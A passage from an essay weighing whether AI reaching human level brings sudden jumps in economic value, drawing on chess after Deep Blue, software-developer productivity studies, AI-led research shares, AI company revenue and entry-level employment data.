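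The cost of keeping a worker may also change. As tractors spread, feed became cheaper, but horses still needed a lot of human care. By 1944 tractors were saving 760 million hours a year of animal care and 940 million hours of field work. AI could also make food and housing cheaper for people, but this would help them compete with machines only if the cost of living fell about as fast as the price of machine time.

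Tabarrok's second reason is that technology and capital make people more productive, whereas a horse can't drive a tractor. This has been true of farmers, who have stayed in business despite falling food prices because each one produces far more. But AI might not need a person to use the new tools. If it can drive the tractor too, investors may prefer a fully automatic tractor to one built for a driver.

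His third reason is that people, unlike horses, own the machines and will spend part of the profits on things other people make, such as handmade goods or personal service. Hanson also finds that average human incomes can rise quickly while wages collapse, if people keep a constant share of capital. But a higher average helps someone with no capital only if the owners buy things from them or share the income. Tabarrok accepts that his case isn't a proof, and that the price of what people produce could fall by more than their productivity rises.

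*The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* supports part of his case. It describes an economy in which machines could produce everything without human help but remain imperfect substitutes for people. Wages can then be high even though they make up only a small part of total income. Hanson gets a similar result when some customers insist on human service. If jobs that only people can do keep a fifth of labour's original share of output, wages rise along with the economy, which doubles every 27 months instead of every 18.

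## What happened to value where AI reached human level

Chess is the longest-running example of customers who insist on human players. Programs overtook the best players between 1997 and 2006, yet professionals still earn a living by playing. Any step change in value from passing human level should have shown up by now.

### Chess after Deep Blue

In *Superhuman intelligence already exists*, Stafford puts the ratings of the best chess programs above 3600 and the highest human rating ever, Carlsen's, at 2882. If the two scales are comparable, Carlsen at his peak could expect to score fewer than two points in a hundred games against one of them. But machines have almost no market share in professional chess, because spectators want to know which person will win. Stafford compares this to live concerts, which survived recorded music. He also says that more people play chess than ever and that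 the world championship draws bigger crowds, though he gives no figures.

For some years after Deep Blue beat the world champion, people could still make machines stronger. Kasparov later described a 2005 online tournament that allowed any mixture of people and computers. Two amateurs with three ordinary computers won it, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Such help works only while the person can tell when the machine is wrong. Someone who would score 2% against a program has little basis for overruling it, so the human contribution presumably faded as programs became much stronger than people.

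Machines did become valuable as teachers, again gradually. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) used a chess engine to judge 11.6 million decisions by elite players. Their decisions mostly improved steadily over four decades, with no period of rapid improvement when computers overtook people. Only the youngest top players improved markedly in the late 1990s. The much stronger neural-network programs of the late 2010s had not yet made a significant difference to the best players.

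The record for youngest chess grandmaster did break its trend. Bobby Fischer set it in 1958 at 15 years and 6 months, and over the next 33 years it fell by only two months, to Judit Polgár. It then fell by 33 months in 11 years, about fifty times as fast, reaching 12 years and 7 months in 2002. Bilalić and colleagues credit the combination of strong programs, home computers and the internet. The record has fallen by three more months since. The fast period began well before Deep Blue's victory, which fits AI Impacts' point that machines help people before they replace them.

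Chess is a poor guide to most work, though. Chess moves have no use outside the game, whereas someone who pays for a tax return wants it to be correct and may not care who prepared it.

### Four thousand questions a month

Jones's example from his own job is closer to ordinary work. Staff at Anthropic used to answer about 4,000 questions a month from newly hired colleagues. Within six months, Jones was getting 80% fewer questions, and Claude was answering 30,000 a month.

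If his colleagues saw the same fall, staff were answering only 800 questions a month. In that case, Claude was answering 3,200 that staff used to handle and another 26,800 that nobody had previously brought to them. Its market share rose from almost nothing to 97%, while the total number of answers grew nearly eightfold.

The value of those answers rose by less. Suppose a question to a colleague costs the company $20 in the two people's time and a question to Claude costs $1. Each of the 3,200 questions that went to Claude instead of a colleague then saves $19, or about $61,000 a month in all. The additional questions must be worth less than $20 each, or people would have asked a colleague. If their values are spread evenly between $1 and $20, the average gain is $9.50 and the total is about $255,000. In this example, four-fifths of the gain comes from questions that used to go unasked.

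Some of the growth in questions must reflect the company's own growth, and people may ask a free assistant things that are hardly worth asking. The account also comes from one insider at the company that makes the product, in a talk about sudden change. Still, it is probably the clearest example of what the human-competition argument predicts for one task in one workplace. Even here the takeover took months, since Claude could answer some questions before others, and Jones had plenty of other work.

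### Software that people write, ship and use

Programming offers far better data because developers record each change they make. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling output, measured in pull requests, within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before it is added.

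The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. Growth averaged about 5% a month. A developer's output rose by only about 12% when they started using AI, then kept rising with use, reaching 1.5 times its pre-AI level after three months and twice its pre-AI level after nine.

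Not all of this was due to AI. After allowing for changes that affected everyone at the company, He and colleagues estimate the increase within each developer's work at 1.46 times. Two stricter methods give smaller estimates of around 15%, one of them indistinguishable from zero, but both probably understate an effect that builds up over time. The company also did not limit spending on AI tools, so most firms would presumably have gained less.

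Programmers widely regarded two models from this period, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, as a step change in ability. He and colleagues looked for increases in output after each release and found some, but they found one just as large after an invented release date in August 2025, when no new model had come out. The company's growing use of AI hides any effect of a particular model.

By the end, AI had written about 90% of the pull requests, so market share had moved almost completely to AI while output had roughly doubled. Monthly spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026, as pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold. Each additional pull request cost roughly $45 in fees for that tool. That is cheap compared with a programmer's salary, but the average fee per pull request rose more than tenfold.

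More pull requests don't necessarily mean more useful software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured what happened to more than 100,000 developers after they adopted AI. They compared each with a similar developer a year earlier and tracked the gains from raw code to finished products. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools, from line autocomplete to agents that work alone.

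| What developers produced | Compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Developers wrote seventeen times as much code but released only 30% more software. The gain may shrink further when the software reaches users. In four large app stores, the number of new apps has grown since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't risen in any of the four. More of the new apps fail to find even a modest audience. Perhaps many of them are poor, or perhaps users need longer to find the good ones. Apps also compete for people's time, so some of the value a new app gains is value that other apps lose.

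Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with the weak-link formula from the discussion of jobs. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows, which corresponds to ρ = −3. Suppose software has just two equally important stages, coding and everything else. If machines make coding unlimited while people do as much of the rest as before, output rises to:

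(½)^(−1/3) ≈ 1.26 times

This is close to the 30% increase in releases, though the real model has more stages and the match is partly luck. It also shows how a jump could come late. If AI then raised the second stage seventeenfold too, output would rise from 1.26 to 17 times its original level, a nearly fourteenfold increase from automating the part that people still did.

But machines may not take over that part all at once. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share with any human review fell from 89% to 68%. The share of changes that developers later had to undo stayed level, which suggests that quality didn't collapse. This measure is crude because it misses code that works today but will be hard to maintain.

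*Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026) describes the same contrast between market share and output on a larger scale. Its estimates come from 30 million commits by 160,000 developers. AI wrote about 29% of the Python functions in the United States, but this raised the number of code contributions by only 3.6%.

### AI that does AI research

In September 2026, Anthropic published a measure of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads", meaning Claude does the work under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the assessment was not independent.

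A rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is very fast, but it is a change in market share. It also started near zero, like the number of Xootr scooters, so there was no earlier trend to break.

For the threshold to matter here, progress itself would have to jump, and Anthropic has found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress. A simple calculation shows why this isn't surprising. If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go only 1 ÷ (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35 times as fast. For the speed to double, Claude would have to lead at least half the work, and more than half if people spent time checking it.

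By the same formula, Claude's 90% share of pull requests would have made the software company ten times as fast. It actually became about twice as fast, so even large shares of the work can bring modest gains. The company could still speed up sharply later if Claude's share approaches 100% and machines take over the checking too, because the formula gives twenty times the old speed at 95% and a hundred times at 99%.

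### Revenue and capability

AI companies' revenue should be a better guide to value than the amount of code AI writes. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in August 2026 that revenue rises about tenfold for every 15-point gain on Epoch's capability index. At the index's recent pace of 14 points a year, revenue would grow eight- to ninefold a year.

How well the AI Futures Project's line fits depends on which company's revenue one plots. According to Sherwood News, OpenAI's annualised revenue passed $20 billion in 2025, up from $6 billion in 2024, and The Business Times reported in August 2026 that it had passed $40 billion. This is roughly threefold growth a year, far below the line. Anthropic has grown much faster and, according to Reuters, passed $65 billion by the end of July 2026.

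On a graph of revenue against the capability index, with revenue on a logarithmic scale, steady tenfold growth per 15 points is a straight line. If customers wanted AI only once it could beat people, revenue would stay almost flat up to some level of the index and then rise steeply, for example tenfold over only 3 points. On the earlier trend, a tenfold rise would have taken about 13 months, whereas capability would rise 3 points in less than three months. By AI Impacts' formula, the discontinuity would be about ten months, so even a step this large would fall far short of the ten-year bar.

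Anthropic's first quarter of 2026 may be the closest thing to a step so far. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said revenue and usage grew at an annual rate of about 80-fold, according to the French technology site Clubic, which means revenue tripled in three months. On the AI Futures Project's trend line, tripling takes about six months, so Anthropic was about three months ahead. The growth surprised the company, which had planned for a tenfold increase. Some customers may have switched when a particular model became good enough for their work, but Anthropic could also have won them from its competitors.

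The model of many tasks predicts a fairly straight line. The revenue data therefore count against a single threshold for the whole economy, though each job could still have a sharp threshold of its own. The evidence isn't strong, because capability and revenue have both risen every year, and almost any two quantities that rise steadily will line up when plotted against each other.

Revenue can also be a misleading measure of value. Users may get much more from AI than they pay for it, and a shortage of computing power can hold sales back when demand is rising. Revenue cannot stay on this trend for long. OpenAI and Anthropic together took in about $105 billion a year by the summer of 2026, roughly a thousandth of world output. At eight- or ninefold growth a year, their revenue would pass today's world output in a little over three years.

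### Jobs for young workers

If machines pass beginners first, as AI Impacts argues, AI should first affect the employment of people who have just started work. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, looked for this effect in payroll records covering millions of American workers. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in less exposed occupations. Their employment in the most exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the less exposed ones (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

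Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of widespread job losses. Total employment in their sample rose by about 6%, and by 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Young workers are less than a tenth of the sample, and a little over half of them had exposed jobs, so the shortfall equals about 1% of all jobs. Employers mostly hired fewer beginners instead of dismissing existing ones. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where people use it mainly as an aid.

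The gap has not widened suddenly. It reached 15% by July 2025, after 32 months, and grew by another four percentage points over the next 11 months. Its growth slowed from just under half a point a month in the first period to a bit more than a third of a point in the second, even though AI improved a great deal in that last year and passed people on many of the tests described earlier.

AI may not have caused the gap. Exposed occupations tend to employ graduates, and when Brynjolfsson and colleagues control for education, the difference between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations halves, from about 18 percentage points to 9, and becomes hard to distinguish from zero. They point out that education could be a rival explanation, or that AI could have its effect through education, since formal education teaches the kind of written-down knowledge that language models handle well.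 Exposed and unexposed occupations had also diverged at times before ChatGPT, and the gap is smaller in national surveys than in the payroll records.

In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) use national survey data to examine unemployment among recent graduates in the summer of 2026. They chose that summer because recent graduates' unemployment tends to be high in summer, and because 2026 may have been the first year when enough workplaces used AI for its effects to show. Unemployment among recent graduates did not spike compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly compared with older graduates or young people without a degree. A broader measure that included graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one was nearly two percentage points higher, but it showed no significant increase either.

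If AI had made new graduates uncompetitive all at once, the effect should have appeared here. But the two studies can both be right. A graduate who can't get a job as a programmer may take one in a shop, which lowers employment in an exposed occupation without adding to unemployment. Surveys also cover far fewer people than payroll records, so they could miss a moderate effect on a small group.

Remote work is the main rival explanation for the fall in hiring of beginners. Jobs that AI can do are often jobs that people can do from home, and new workers may be harder to train at a distance. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) studied 243 million hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. They found that exposure to AI, considered alone, predicts a fall in the hiring of beginners. When they considered both factors together,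 the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

The timing supports them, because the decline in junior hiring began in early 2022, several months before ChatGPT's release, as Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* emphasises. The economist Joshua Mask found that new workers in occupations suited to remote work earn less than others, but no consistent harm in occupations exposed to AI, according to Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work not AI may be hurting young job seekers* (2026).

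The American payroll records fit this explanation less well. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for remote work using Lambert and Schindler's own measure, the gap shrinks only from 18 percentage points to 15. An early start in 2022 also can't explain why the gap kept widening until mid-2026. Forked Lightning suggests the two causes may be connected, because remote work split junior jobs into separate, routine tasks that machines could later take over. If so, measuring one effect while holding the other constant may be the wrong approach.

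NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job* (2026) describes an analysis of more than 21,000 American firms by two companies, Ramp and Revelio Labs. The firms that invested most in AI had 12% more entry-level employees two years after adopting it. This doesn't show that AI led them to hire, because fast-growing firms may simply buy more of everything, including AI.

Employers' plans suggest a gradual change that depends on the task. Rost and Stephany (2026), in *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms in summer 2026. They asked some managers to imagine needing more capacity for standardised work, and others to imagine needing it for work that requires judgement and knowledge of the context. The options in both cases were AI and a new entry-level employee. Managers were less willing to choose AI for the complex work, by about half a point on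 a five-point scale.

These answers concern an imagined situation, and firms may act differently when filling a real post. But they suggest that beginners at the same firm could lose their advantage over machines in different years, depending on their work. The managers also expected AI to reduce their hiring over the next two years, especially at entry level. They expected to hire fewer experienced staff too, although Rost and Stephany had predicted that firms would want more of them to supervise the machines.
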